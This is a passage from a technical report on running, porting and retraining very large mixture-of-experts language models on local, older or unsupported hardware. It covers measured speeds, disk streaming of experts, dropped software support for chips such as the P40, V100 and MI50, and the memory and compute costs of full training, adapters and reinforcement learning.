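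Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, wrote in May 2026 that this was the first local model he used for serious work he would normally give to Claude or GPT. That is one user's impression, and rounding to 2 bits made the smaller models in the studies described earlier much worse.

The table compares speeds measured in 2026 with the maximum speeds that memory bandwidth would allow, counting only the reading of the weights. All speeds are in tokens per second for one user. The GLM-5 result comes from oMLX's *GLM-5-4bit_副本*, a page of user benchmarks. GLM-5, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active.

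| Machine | Model | Bits per parameter | Context (tokens) | Prefill | Decode | Decode ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two EPYC 9355s, one RTX 5090 | DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 32,000 | up to 1,200 | 20 | 39 |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | V4-Flash | 2.6 | 16,384 | 573 | 36 | 72 |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | V4-Flash | 2.6 | 65,536 | 399 | 28 | 72 |
| DGX Spark | V4-Flash | 2.6 | 16,384 | 872 | 15 | 32 |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | V4-Flash | 2.6 | 11,709 | 468 | 27 | 96 |
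| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | GLM-5 | about 4.5 | 16,384 | 120 | 13 | 36 |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | V4-Pro | about 2.3 | 32,768 | 139 | 10 | 25 |

The server, the DGX Spark and the MacBook at 16,384 tokens reach about half their ceilings. The M3 Ultra reaches only 28 to 38%, perhaps because it is two chips joined together. Its V4 results also come from an earlier version of ds4.

Software can affect speed more than bandwidth does. On a DGX Spark, the first version of the 2-bit recipe for vLLM ran at about two tokens per second, while ds4 reaches 18 with a short context. noze's *Local inference on DGX Spark* reports 26 tokens per second.

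The Macs' slow prefill reflects their low arithmetic throughput. The M3 Ultra prefills V4-Flash at 468 tokens per second, which works out to about 12 trillion operations per second, or 4% of an A100's peak. It takes almost four minutes to process 32,768 tokens with V4-Pro, and GLM-5 took 137 seconds to start answering a 16,384-token prompt.

### Linking several machines

Two Macs can hold a model that is too large for one. Two M3 Ultras with 512 GB each ran a 4-bit V4-Pro at 11.5 tokens per second in a short test. A second Mac can also speed up prefill. Sanfilippo connected two M5 Max MacBooks with a Thunderbolt cable and ran V4-Flash with pipeline parallelism, with half of the layers on each. Prefill for an input of 64,000 tokens rose from 354 to 655 tokens per second. A pipeline can't speed up decode for a single user, and in a separate test decode fell from 30.6 to 24.7 tokens per second.

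A later version of the engine's documentation, Sanfilippo's *ds4*, adds V4.1-Flash. Quantized to 2 bits, the model's experts fit across two 128 GB Macs, while the large lookup tables stay on disk.

Different machines can also divide the work. The DGX Spark is faster than the Macs at prefill but slower at decode. EXO Labs, a company that makes software for linking such machines, connected a Spark to an M3 Ultra. Willison reports in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* that this made a small Llama model 2.8 times as fast with an 8,192-token prompt.

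### Streaming experts from disk

A machine can run a model that doesn't fit in its memory at all by reading experts from disk. *colibrì* documents Colibri, an engine for this purpose. For GLM-5.2, a later version of GLM-5, it works in four steps:

1. It keeps the parts that every token uses in memory, where they take 9.9 GB at 4 bits.
2. In each layer, the router picks eight of 256 experts.
3. The engine takes the experts it can from a cache in memory and reads the others from disk, computing with the first group in the meantime.
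4. It records which experts the user's work needs most often and keeps those in memory.

The disk sets a minimum time:

seconds per token ≥ expert data per token × share missing from memory / disk speed

GLM-5.2 uses about 11 GB of expert weights per token. Sleeping Robots' *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri* describes a test on a desktop with 128 GB of memory and a drive that reads 3 GB per second. The cache supplied 68% of the expert weights, so reading the rest from the drive took at least 1.2 seconds per token. The measured speed was 0.31 tokens per second, or 3.2 seconds per token.

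Skipping the experts the router weighted least raised the speed to 0.42 tokens per second but made the model somewhat less accurate. Even then, multiplying the experts took slightly longer than waiting for the disk. Speculative decoding slowed the full model to 0.28 tokens per second because it needs extra experts.

Colibri's documentation lists results from other machines:

| Machine | Model | Tokens per second |
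|---|---|---|
| Laptop with 25 GB of memory | GLM-5.2, 4-bit | 0.05–0.1 |
| Desktop with 128 GB, after warming up | GLM-5.2, 4-bit | 1.83 |
| Six RTX 5090s, all experts in memory | GLM-5.2, 4-bit | 9.0–9.2 |
| Desktop with 32 GB | V4-Flash, original 4-bit experts | 0.93 |
| Desktop with 62 GB and a 24 GB graphics card | V4-Flash, about 2-bit | 6.2 |
| Disk reading 6.3 GB per second | Kimi K3, original 4-bit experts | 0.11 |

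The desktop with the graphics card does well because almost all of the 85 GB model file fits in memory. Kimi K3 takes 9.4 seconds per token, so a 2,000-token answer takes more than five hours. Reading its experts alone, roughly 26 GB per token, takes about four seconds.

General-purpose software can also stream a model from disk. *I ran GLM-5.1 (754B, 176GB GGUF) on a 16GB RAM APU machine* describes using llama.cpp and letting the operating system fetch parts of the file as needed. Each token took 22.7 seconds, compared with the 15 seconds expected from the disk's speed.

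### Prices and power

At $3 per GB, the memory in Wang and colleagues' server would cost about $3,500. A shortage that began in late 2025 has made memory much more expensive, and each $10 increase per GB adds about $11,500 to the cost of this server. Building one from new parts may therefore no longer save much, though people who already own an old server full of memory avoid that cost.

The shortage can also affect complete machines. Apple launched the 512 GB Mac Studio at $9,499 in March 2025, and Nvidia launched the DGX Spark at $3,999 that October. In 2026, a user on Moonshot AI's page put the cost of 16 DGX Sparks for Kimi K3, including cables and a network switch, at about $100,000, or over $6,000 per machine. Osman (2026), the founder of a company that sells local AI systems, said in the talk *The Desktop Frontier* that used RTX 3090 cards cost more than they did at launch.

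Power is less of an obstacle. The manufacturers' maximum ratings are about 1,140 watts for two EPYC 9355s and one RTX 5090 combined, 270 watts for an M3 Ultra Mac Studio, and 240 watts for a DGX Spark. All three can run from a household socket, whereas Nvidia's server with eight A100s can draw 6,500 watts.

### One user, many users and training

These machines suit one patient user who wants to keep prompts and answers private. A MacBook running V4-Flash at 36 tokens per second generates a 10,000-token reasoning trace in under five minutes. Slow prefill delays agents less when the software keeps the KV cache between steps and processes only the new text. In one Colibri test with a smaller model, this cut an agent's second turn from 86 seconds to 4.9 seconds with 14,810 tokens of context.

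Serving many users at once is much harder. An M3 Ultra running GLM-5 produced 17.1 tokens per second for one request and 44.1 for eight simultaneous requests, or about 5.5 each. The eight A800s described earlier produced 1,232 tokens per second for 16 users, but they were running V4-Flash, a smaller model.

Training would be even slower. It takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as prefill, so an M3 Ultra would need more than a week to train V4-Flash on 100 million tokens. Full-parameter fine-tuning would also require far more memory than the machine has.

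### Smaller models on one gaming card

An individual can also choose a smaller model that fits entirely on one card. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best such models matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. It considered models with 4-bit weights and up to 28 billion parameters for the 24 GB RTX 4090, or up to 40 billion for the 32 GB RTX 5090. It fitted a trend line to each group's best models and measured the average distance between the two lines.

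| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, users' preferences between answers | 12.4 months |

Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for specific benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag in users' preferences fits this warning. The estimate also assumes a context of only 8,000 tokens, and a long reasoning trace would leave less memory for parameters. But the estimate excludes larger models that keep some of their experts in ordinary memory.

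The 28-billion-parameter limit also applies to the older RTX 3090, which has 24 GB too. Osman uses these cards for Qwen models with 27 billion parameters.

Osman also predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, about 18 months after the talk. The talk cited a study of 51 models in which the number of parameters needed for a given score on five benchmarks halved about every three and a half months. At that pace, going from 744 billion parameters to 40 billion would take about 15 months. But the study tested models before any training as assistants or agents, so the trend may not hold for long agent tasks.

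## When software stops supporting a chip

The P40 and V100 still compute as fast as they did at launch, but since 2025 Nvidia's compiler, PyTorch's ready-made builds and the main serving engines have dropped support for both. Programs that already run on these chips keep running, but new models are harder to run because each new design needs new code. The A100 has lost much less support so far, mainly in the newest attention kernels.

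### The layers between a model and a chip

A model reaches the chip through several layers of software.

| Layer | What it does | What happens when it drops a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Lets the operating system and programs use the chip | The owner has to keep an old driver |
| Toolkit (Nvidia's CUDA, AMD's ROCm) | Turns source code into machine code for particular chips | Existing programs still run, but developers need an old toolkit to compile new ones |
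| Math libraries, such as Nvidia's cuDNN | Supply fast routines for common operations | Programs need an old version of the library |
| PyTorch | Supplies the general operations that most model code uses | The owner has to keep an old version or compile a new one |
| Serving engine, such as vLLM or SGLang | Loads the model, batches requests and manages the KV cache | The owner misses the engine's support for later models |
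| Model-specific kernels | Run a model's own type of attention or its 4-bit experts | The engine falls back on a slower general kernel or can't run the model |

Nvidia gives each chip design a version number, called its compute capability. The P40 has 6.1, the V100 7.0, the T4 7.5, the A100 8.0 and the H100 9.0. A compiled program contains machine code for some of these versions. Code for 6.0 also runs on a 6.1 chip, but code for 7.5 does not. A program without suitable code stops with an error the first time it tries to run a computation on the chip.

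### Nvidia and PyTorch

CUDA 13.0, released in August 2025, cannot compile for chips with compute capabilities below 7.5, according to Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support*. This excludes the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations, including the P40 (Pascal) and V100 (Volta). Developers can still compile for these chips with CUDA 12.9. Driver branch 580 is the last that works with them, and Nvidia will support it until mid-2028.

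PyTorch followed in stages. It publishes each release in several builds, one for each CUDA version, and the build determines which chips work. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains that PyTorch made the first cut so it could update cuDNN, whose new versions no longer supported Volta. The CUDA 12.6 build of release 2.11 still supported all three old generations.

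That build ended with release 2.14, according to PyTorch's *Notice* (2026). Owners of these chips have to stay on 2.14 or earlier, or compile later releases themselves with a CUDA 12 toolkit. PyTorch still compiles one CUDA 12.6 version as an automatic check, so its developers should notice if a change breaks such builds. They particularly asked to hear from users of the V100, the most widely deployed of the affected chips. AMD's *ROCm 10.2.0 compatibility matrix* (2026) lists release 2.15, so it is already out.

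PyTorch has defaulted to CUDA 13 since release 2.11, so even while a suitable build existed, a P40 owner who followed the standard instructions got one that could not use the card.

Turing (the T4's generation) and Ampere (the A100's) still have ready-made builds. Nvidia's compiler dropped Volta eight years after the V100 launched. If the A100 is supported for the same length of time, it would lose support in 2028, though this extrapolates from only one generation.

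### AMD's MI50

AMD dropped the MI50 sooner. The chip launched in 2018, and ROCm 5.7, from 2023, was the last release to support it fully. According to AMD's *ROCm 6.1.0 Release*, the MI50 would get no new features or speed improvements from ROCm 6.0 on, and would get bug fixes and critical security patches only until the second quarter of 2024. The oldest data-centre chips in the current compatibility matrix are from the MI100 series, released in 2020, so the MI210 still has support.

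Official support lists do not always match what the code allows. An installation script in *Running LLMs on Strix Halo* shows that vLLM's build file still listed the MI50's architecture in late 2025, long after AMD had ended support for the chip. The file did not list Strix Halo, a much newer AMD chip, so the script had to add it.

### Serving engines and attention kernels

vLLM's GPU installation guide requires an Nvidia chip with a compute capability of at least 7.5, or an AMD chip from the MI200 series onward. An earlier edition still accepted the V100.

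SGLang's *Installation* shows how dropping support in one layer of software can end it in the next. SGLang ended its CUDA 12 versions with release 0.5.19 because it moved to PyTorch 2.14, which has no build for CUDA 12.9. The A100 works with CUDA 13, but the modified DeepSeek V4-Flash for A100s needs a patched SGLang 0.5.16, so its users miss later SGLang improvements until someone updates the patch.

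FlashAttention has the strictest limits. It is a widely used set of kernels that compute attention in small blocks, so the chip never writes the full table of scores to its main memory. Version 2 needs an Ampere, Ada or Hopper chip, according to FlashAttention's *flash-attn 2.8.3.post1*, which refers Turing users to version 1. Dao-AILab's *FlashAttention-4 (CuTeDSL)* supports only Hopper and Blackwell.

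| Software | P40 | V100 | T4 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia driver 580 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CUDA 13 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| PyTorch 2.15, ready-made | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| PyTorch 2.15, compiled by the owner | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| vLLM and SGLang, current versions | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| FlashAttention-2 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
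| FlashAttention-4 | no | no | no | no | yes |

A "no" means that the developers don't support the chip, but volunteers have already added support in some cases. For example, *flash attention turing* ports FlashAttention to Turing chips and runs up to 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch's own attention. It includes the backward pass, which is required for training.

### DeepSeek V4-Flash on four P40s and on a Strix Halo

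*Running DeepSeek V4 Flash on AMD Strix Halo* describes how an engineer tried in May 2026 to run DeepSeek V4-Flash on a server with four P40s (96 GB of memory in total) and on a small desktop with AMD's Strix Halo chip (128 GB of unified memory). The model failed on the P40s but ran on the Strix Halo in a 58 GB version, compressed to about 1.6 bits per parameter.

The article blames the P40s' lack of the right instructions, and also their memory. Neither explanation holds up well.

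On the P40s, the engineer ran DeepSeek's own PyTorch code with the CUDA 12.8 build of PyTorch 2.11. Even ordinary 32-bit multiplication failed, because that build contains no code for Pascal, the P40's architecture. The CUDA 12.6 build of the same release does, so basic operations should have worked with it without compiling anything. DeepSeek's code would probably still have failed, because its kernels for 8-bit and 4-bit weights are written for Hopper or newer chips.

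The engineer ran llama.cpp on the Strix Halo instead of that code, using a file that contained no 8-bit floating-point (FP8) weights. The article credits the machine's native FP8 support, but AMD's graphics designs gained FP8 matrix arithmetic only in the following generation, RDNA 4. The two machines therefore differed in software at least as much as in hardware.

The article does not report trying llama.cpp on the P40s, although that was an option. teamblobfish's *DeepSeek V4 Flash GGUF*, the source of the compressed file, recommends a modified llama.cpp with code for Nvidia chips. The llama.cpp version on the Strix Halo shares most of its source code with the Nvidia version, and the engineer's main fix was in a CUDA source file.

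Memory would not have been the obstacle either. The four P40s have 96 GB in total, which leaves 38 GB free after loading the 58 GB version and 28 GB after loading the next larger one, at 67.5 GB. According to the article, the larger version plus working space would not fit on the cards without using the server's ordinary memory, but context takes up little of the free space. Morishige's test of V4-Flash in llama.cpp on a DGX Spark implies a cache of about 29 KB per token, or roughly 1 GB for 32,768 tokens.

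The P40s might even have been reasonably fast. The larger 2-bit version requires reading 8.5 GB per token, so with pipeline parallelism, one card's bandwidth of 346 GB per second would allow about 40 tokens per second. Actual speeds would be lower, but reaching them would not require FP8 circuits.

The success on the Strix Halo was also limited. The engineer estimated a speed of one or two tokens per second but did not measure it. When asked what two plus two is, the model began its reasoning and then repeated a single symbol. Better software later made the same hardware useful. *DeepSeek V4 Flash on AMD Strix Halo* reports up to 32 tokens per second, twice the speed it lists for the DwarfStar engine.

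### A 35-billion-parameter model on a 2011 Tesla

Opus and Lu (2026), in *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6 GB 2011 GPU*, used hand-written software on a much older card, the Tesla C2075, which has 6 GB of memory and a peak of about one trillion 32-bit operations per second. CUDA 8.0 is the last toolkit that can compile for it. The card lacks Tensor Cores, fast 16-bit arithmetic and even the P40's instruction for 8-bit integer products.

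The model was Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token. Opus and Lu deleted half of its experts and rounded the rest to 4 bits, which left about 10.5 GB, still nearly twice the card's memory. They kept the experts in the server's memory and divided the work:

1. For prefill, the server sends one layer's experts at a time to the card, which applies them to the whole prompt before the next layer arrives.
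2. For decode, the server's two Intel processors, also from 2011, do all the work, because sending experts to the card for a single token would take too long.

After Opus and Lu rewrote the code to use whole-number instructions, the processors generated 8.6 tokens per second, up from 2.8. The card was idle during generation. When Opus and Lu had it compute the model's last layer, the time per token rose from 116 to 139 milliseconds.

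The card helped only with prefill. It processed a 947-token prompt in 37.5 seconds. The processors would need about 110 seconds at their decode speed, so the card was at most about three times as fast. Its advantage may be smaller, because the processors can also speed up prefill by applying each expert to many prompt tokens at once. The paper doesn't report prefill times for the processors alone.

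Opus and Lu also report that three rewrites of the card's kernels brought no gain, and that running two threads per processor core instead of one made decode 15 times slower. They conclude that prefill is near the hardware's practical limit unless the algorithm changes. The quality of the shortened model is less certain, since the paper's main evidence is a small exam-grading task.

The model is smaller than the paper's label "frontier-class" suggests, since DeepSeek V4-Flash has eight times as many parameters. But the experiment shows that a chip can run a 2026 model design nearly a decade after losing support from the official compiler. The P40 is far easier to use, with four times the memory, about twelve times the 32-bit arithmetic rate and a toolkit from 2025.

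### Who writes the missing code

Model developers usually write software for the chips they use, and chip makers pay engineers to support the chips they currently sell. Old chips depend on volunteers and on cloud companies with spare hardware for software support.

Cloud companies do the porting work when prices justify it. Doubleword's *Bringing up DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD MI300X* (2026) describes a port to AMD's chip from 2023. Doubleword says it did this because computing power is scarce, with one-year rental prices for H100s up 40% in five months. If the shortage continues, work on older chips could also become worthwhile.

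Volunteers tend to adapt llama.cpp, which has its own kernels and doesn't need PyTorch. iacopPBK added kernels for the MI50 to *llama.cpp-gfx906* in January 2026, more than a year after AMD's last fixes. Such work depends on someone owning the chip. Users maintain DwarfStar's AMD version in a separate branch because antirez has no AMD hardware to test on.

The amount of work varies widely:

- The engineer with the Strix Halo corrected some two dozen lines in which the file and the program used different names, then patched one kernel. The article calls this an afternoon of debugging.
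- Full support for V4 in llama.cpp took 4,698 added lines in 25 files. Morishige, in *Tried running DeepSeek V4 Flash-0731 on a single DGX Spark with llama.cpp*, dates it to 29 June 2026, about two months after the model's release. Fixes followed in July, and the project closed two proposals for speculative decoding without merging them.
- SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* traces the work on a current AMD chip. Changes from at least five contributors raised throughput per chip 110-fold in 26 days.

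The last case shows how slow a first working version can be, even on a chip its maker is eager to sell. No company has a similar reason to spend weeks tuning V4-Pro for the MI50.

The work of porting doesn't grow with the number of chips, however. Once one person publishes working code, everyone with the same chip can download it. The delay may also be temporary. On Morishige's DGX Spark, llama.cpp ended up faster than the specialised DwarfStar engine, at 16.1 tokens per second against 13.6 with 32,768 tokens of context. But each new model design can require more porting, and a chip with few remaining users may not get it.

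### AI agents as porters

AI coding agents should lower this cost because a kernel has a clear test: its output must nearly match that of a slower reference version. An agent can run that test, measure the kernel's speed, and try again. Opus and Lu checked parts of their engine against a reference, and their image-processing code matched it to about four parts in ten thousand.

Their paper might itself be an example, because the first author's name, A. C. Opus, may refer to Anthropic's Claude Opus models. But the paper doesn't mention any use of AI, so readers can't tell from it how much labour an agent saved.

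Scores on general programming tasks give indirect evidence of how well a model could write the code that older chips need. In DeepSeek's own tests, which Morishige quotes, V4-Flash's score on DeepSWE rose from 7.3% in the April preview to 54.4% in the July version, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 58.0%. Both versions run on the same chips, so an owner of A100s could use the July version to write the code those chips need for the next model.

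These scores don't directly measure how well agents write fast kernels for a discontinued chip. Public examples for such chips are scarcer, and an agent has to test its code on the real hardware. Agents can't remove physical limits, such as the C2075's 6 GB of memory. They are most likely to help where the chip is good enough and only the code is missing, as with the P40 and V100.

### Security without updates

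A driver that no longer gets security fixes becomes riskier over time. AMD's official releases stopped providing these fixes for the MI50 in 2024, and they will end for the P40 and V100 in 2028. Compiling the latest PyTorch gives an owner PyTorch's newest fixes but doesn't repair the driver.

Volunteers can do more to support AMD's chips than Nvidia's. AMD's Linux driver is open source, so they can keep repairing it. Nvidia has opened its driver's kernel code only for Turing and later generations, so owners of the older P40 and V100 depend on Nvidia for driver fixes. An old driver may stop working with new versions of Linux, and the owner then has to keep an older version of Linux too.

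The security risk of running unsupported software depends on who can reach the machine. A cloud company or university that lets strangers run programs on its chips risks one user reading another's data or taking over the server, and may have to retire the chips for that reason alone. A public chat service exposes less, but flaws in an outdated serving engine could still let an attacker in. A single user with an offline machine faces almost no risk and can keep the same driver, engine and model for as long as the hardware lasts.

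## Retraining a model of 600 billion parameters or more

Training a model takes more memory than running it because the software has to store several extra numbers to update each parameter. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, it fits on nine 80 GB A100s, but retraining all of it in the usual way takes at least 135. Those 135 chips could train it on a billion tokens in about five hours.

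### Sixteen bytes per parameter

A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes text and predicts each next token. The backward pass works back through the layers to calculate each parameter's gradient, which measures how the prediction error would change if that parameter changed. An optimizer then adjusts the parameters. The most common optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages per parameter and uses them to set the size of each adjustment.

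| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The parameter at 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient at 16 bits | 2 |
| A master copy of the parameter at 32 bits | 4 |
| Running average of the gradients at 32 bits | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradients at 32 bits | 4 |

The 32-bit master copy is needed because 16-bit values are too coarse to record small adjustments. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.00012 apart, so an adjustment of 0.000001 would be lost to rounding. The master copy accumulates such adjustments until they are large enough to change the BF16 value.

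At 16 bytes each, 671 billion parameters need 10.7 TB of memory, or 135 A100s. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), Nvidia's open-source training program keeps gradients at 32 bits. This raises the requirement to 18 bytes per parameter, or 151 A100s.

### Arithmetic and training time

The arithmetic follows from a simple formula:

operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens

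For each token, the forward pass takes two operations per active parameter and the backward pass takes four. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters on a billion tokens therefore takes 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations. An A100 running at 30% of its peak 16-bit rate would need about 660 hours.

Published speeds support this estimate. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens on H800s, a version of the H100 for China with slower NVLink. That is 180 GPU-hours per billion tokens, or 570 A100-hours if training time depends only on 16-bit arithmetic speed. A slower run described below implies about 790 A100-hours per billion.

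The next table applies both calculations to four models.

| Model | Training memory | A100s needed to hold it | A100-hours per billion tokens | Hours on that many A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.7 TB | 135 | 660 | 4.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6 TB | 208 | 570 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 25.6 TB | 320 | 870 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.8 TB | 560 | 1,850 | 3.3 |

Memory thus determines the minimum cluster size, while the time a job takes depends on the amount of computation. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each would take the 135 A100s 15 minutes. Repeating DeepSeek-V3's original training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take them eight years.

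### Activations and recomputation

The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results from the forward pass that the software has to store for the backward pass. For DeepSeek-V3 on 256 chips at 16 bits, Nvidia's report lists 36.4 GB per chip for weights and gradients, 32.1 GB for the master copy and running averages, and 131 GB for activations. The total of 199.5 GB is far more memory than an A100 or H100 has.

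Recomputation saves memory by discarding some activations and calculating them again when the backward pass needs them. Recomputing all activations adds about a third to the arithmetic. Megatron Core recomputes only operations that have large results but take little compute to repeat, which saves 42.4 GB per chip for less than 5% more arithmetic. Applying the router's weights earlier in each expert saves another 26.3 GB without overhead.

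That still leaves about 131 GB. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (*Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, 2026) fitted a model of DeepSeek-V3's size onto 256 Hopper chips of 80 GB by also recomputing attention and the experts. Their 16-bit run used 68% of the memory and processed 1,122 tokens per second per chip, about 25% of peak by the simple formula. An A100 has the same memory and also trains in BF16, so the same arrangement should fit on 256 of them.

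### Sharding, smaller optimizers and offloading

Large clusters often train several copies of a model on different text and average their gradients. Sharding avoids storing the same optimizer data with every copy. In Megatron Core, each chip then needs

bytes per parameter it holds = 6 + 12 / number of copies

Full sharding also divides the parameters and gradients among the chips, which collect each layer's parameters just before using them. This removes duplicates, but the cluster still has to hold one complete copy of the sharded data.

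An 8-bit optimizer stores each running average in one byte, which cuts memory use from 16 bytes per parameter to 10 and the minimum number of A100s for DeepSeek-R1 from 135 to 84. It converts the averages to 32 bits for the calculation, so the method doesn't inherently require 8-bit arithmetic circuits.

Offloading goes further by keeping the master copy and running averages, which neither the forward nor the backward pass uses, in the server's ordinary memory or on disk. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes how to hide most of the transfer time by loading the next block's data and sending back the previous block's while the chip updates the current block of parameters.

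With offloading, DeepSeek-R1's weights and gradients take 2.7 TB on the accelerators. Six servers with eight A100s each could hold them and leave 24 GB per chip for activations, though fitting the activations in that space would require heavy recomputation. The other 8 TB would go in the servers' ordinary memory, at 1.3 TB per server. Moving it in and out at full PCIe speed would add about ten seconds to each update. Training on a billion tokens would take at least 14 hours, almost three times as long as without offloading, but on a cluster a third of the size.

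LMSYS used this approach to train DeepSeek V4.1-Flash on 16 GB300 chips, keeping the running averages on local disks and freezing the lookup tables. At 16 bytes per parameter, the other 552 billion parameters would need 8.8 TB of memory, nearly twice what the 16 chips have.

### Traffic between servers

A cluster with enough memory can still be too slow if its network is weak. Expert parallelism requires two exchanges between chips in every mixture-of-experts layer. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 such layers, so the forward pass requires 116 exchanges and the backward pass requires another 116.

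If every chip handles 4,096 tokens and the experts are spread over eight servers, each chip sends about 95 GB to other servers over those 232 exchanges. An A100 running at its peak rate needs 2.9 seconds to do the arithmetic for the same tokens. The traffic takes 1.9 seconds if every chip has its own 400-gigabit network card, but about a minute if the eight chips in a server share one 100-gigabit card. Recomputing the experts adds to the traffic because it repeats some of the exchanges.

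Nvidia's engineers found that the exchanges took 40 to 60% of training time on H100s before optimization. They reduced the visible delay to under 5% by running the exchanges during calculations. A100s calculate more slowly, which leaves more time for a transfer to finish during a calculation, but this can't make up for a network that is 30 times too slow.

In the closest test of such training on A100-like chips, the Shenzhen team trained all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910C. Each of the chip's processors has 64 GB of memory and no 8-bit floating-point hardware, and can do about a fifth more 16-bit arithmetic per second than an A100. The training raised the model's average score on operations research problems, such as planning deliveries, from 70.2% to 77.3%.

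Public training recipes reached 11.7% of the Ascend chips' peak rate. In a profiled training step, communication took 52% of the chips' working time, and the backward pass of V4's sparse attention was the slowest single calculation. Better scheduling and new kernels raised the rate to 34.2% of peak. An A100 owner without the expertise to make similar improvements might start near 11.7%. At that rate, DeepSeek-R1 would need 1,700 A100-hours per billion tokens. The Ascend machines also have fast links between servers that most A100 clusters lack.

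### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter leaves the original matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, which are the only parts that training changes:

new matrix = W + B × A

For a matrix with m rows and n columns, an adapter of rank r has r × (m + n) parameters. One of DeepSeek-V3's expert matrices is 7,168 by 2,048, so it has 14.7 million parameters. A rank-16 adapter for it has about 147,000 parameters, or 1% as many.

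Adapters on every expert matrix would have 6.6 billion parameters and need 105 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. The frozen model needs no gradients, master copy or running averages, so it takes 1.34 TB at 16 bits. Three servers with a total of 24 A100s could hold everything, with 20 GB per chip left for activations. Training also takes a third less arithmetic, because the backward pass doesn't compute gradients for the frozen parameters. A billion tokens would take about 440 A100-hours, or 18 hours on the 24 chips.

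If the owner also quantizes the frozen model to 4 bits and converts it to 16 bits during each calculation, the total drops to about 460 GB, which fits on one server with eight A100s. That server would process the 50-million-token example above in about three hours, plus the time for conversion and recomputation. These figures are calculated and assume that someone has written the kernels.

Adapters can learn less than full training, but reinforcement learning may not need much capacity. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information per attempt, so 100,000 attempts supply at most 100,000 bits, which is very little compared with the size of an adapter. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites work in which adapters matched full training in reinforcement learning even at the lowest ranks. Its other examples are small models: a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA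 model and a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose reasoning improved substantially for about $9 of computing.

### Number formats on A100s and V100s

DeepSeek released V3 and R1 with mostly 8-bit weights, which an A100 owner has to expand to 16 bits for full-parameter training. Expanding Kimi K3 to 16 bits more than triples the size of its file. To run the trained model cheaply, the owner then has to quantize it again, and the rounding can undo some of what the model learned unless the training already included it.

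Training without 8-bit arithmetic is less of a slowdown than one would expect from the chips' peak rates. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 8-bit training on Hopper was only 3% faster than 16-bit training, and on a 236-billion-parameter model with the same recomputation it was slower. Converting between formats used up much of the gain. On Nvidia's newer GB200, 8-bit training of DeepSeek-V3 was 22% faster.

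Zhang and colleagues also used MXFP4, a 4-bit format that Hopper can't multiply. Their software stores activations and sends them to the experts in MXFP4, then converts them to 8 bits for multiplication. This reduced memory use enough to avoid most recomputation and raised speed from 1,157 to 1,302 tokens per second per chip. An A100 could in principle store activations the same way and convert them to BF16, but it would need different kernels. The evidence on quality is limited because the team compared training error only on a 16-billion-parameter model, where it was 0.6% higher than with BF16.

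V100s have no BF16 hardware and have to use FP16, which has a much narrower range. Small gradients turn into zero, so the software multiplies the loss by a large factor before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same factor afterwards. If a number overflows, the software skips the update and tries a smaller factor. FP16 is more precise than BF16 within its range, though, and Nvidia's report mentions several studies that found it more stable for some reinforcement learning settings. Memory and software are larger problems. DeepSeek-R1 would need 336 V100s of 32 GB, and the owner would have to write or adapt kernels for both the forward and backward passes.

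### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning doesn't start from finished examples. The model generates its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report from the company RadixArk on its open-source training program, describes a loop with these stages:

1. Copies of the model each take a task and generate rollouts. For a coding agent, a rollout may include dozens of commands and their results.
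2. A checker scores each rollout, for example by running a set of tests on the finished program.
3. The software compares rollouts of the same task. If two out of eight succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight get the same score, there is nothing to learn from them.
4. The training software runs a forward and backward pass over the rollouts and updates the parameters.
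5. It copies the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts, and the loop starts again.

Stage 4 works only if the training software and the generating software agree on each token's probability. Small numerical differences can send a token to different experts in the two programs, so the update may change an expert that wasn't used to generate the answer. Miles can record which experts each token used during generation and use the same experts in training. For a rollout of 32,000 tokens in a 60-layer model, the record takes about 60 MB. Miles can also limit the influence of tokens whose two probabilities differ widely. An owner who generates rollouts on one type of chip and trains on another would probably depend more on these corrections.

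### Why generation takes most of the time

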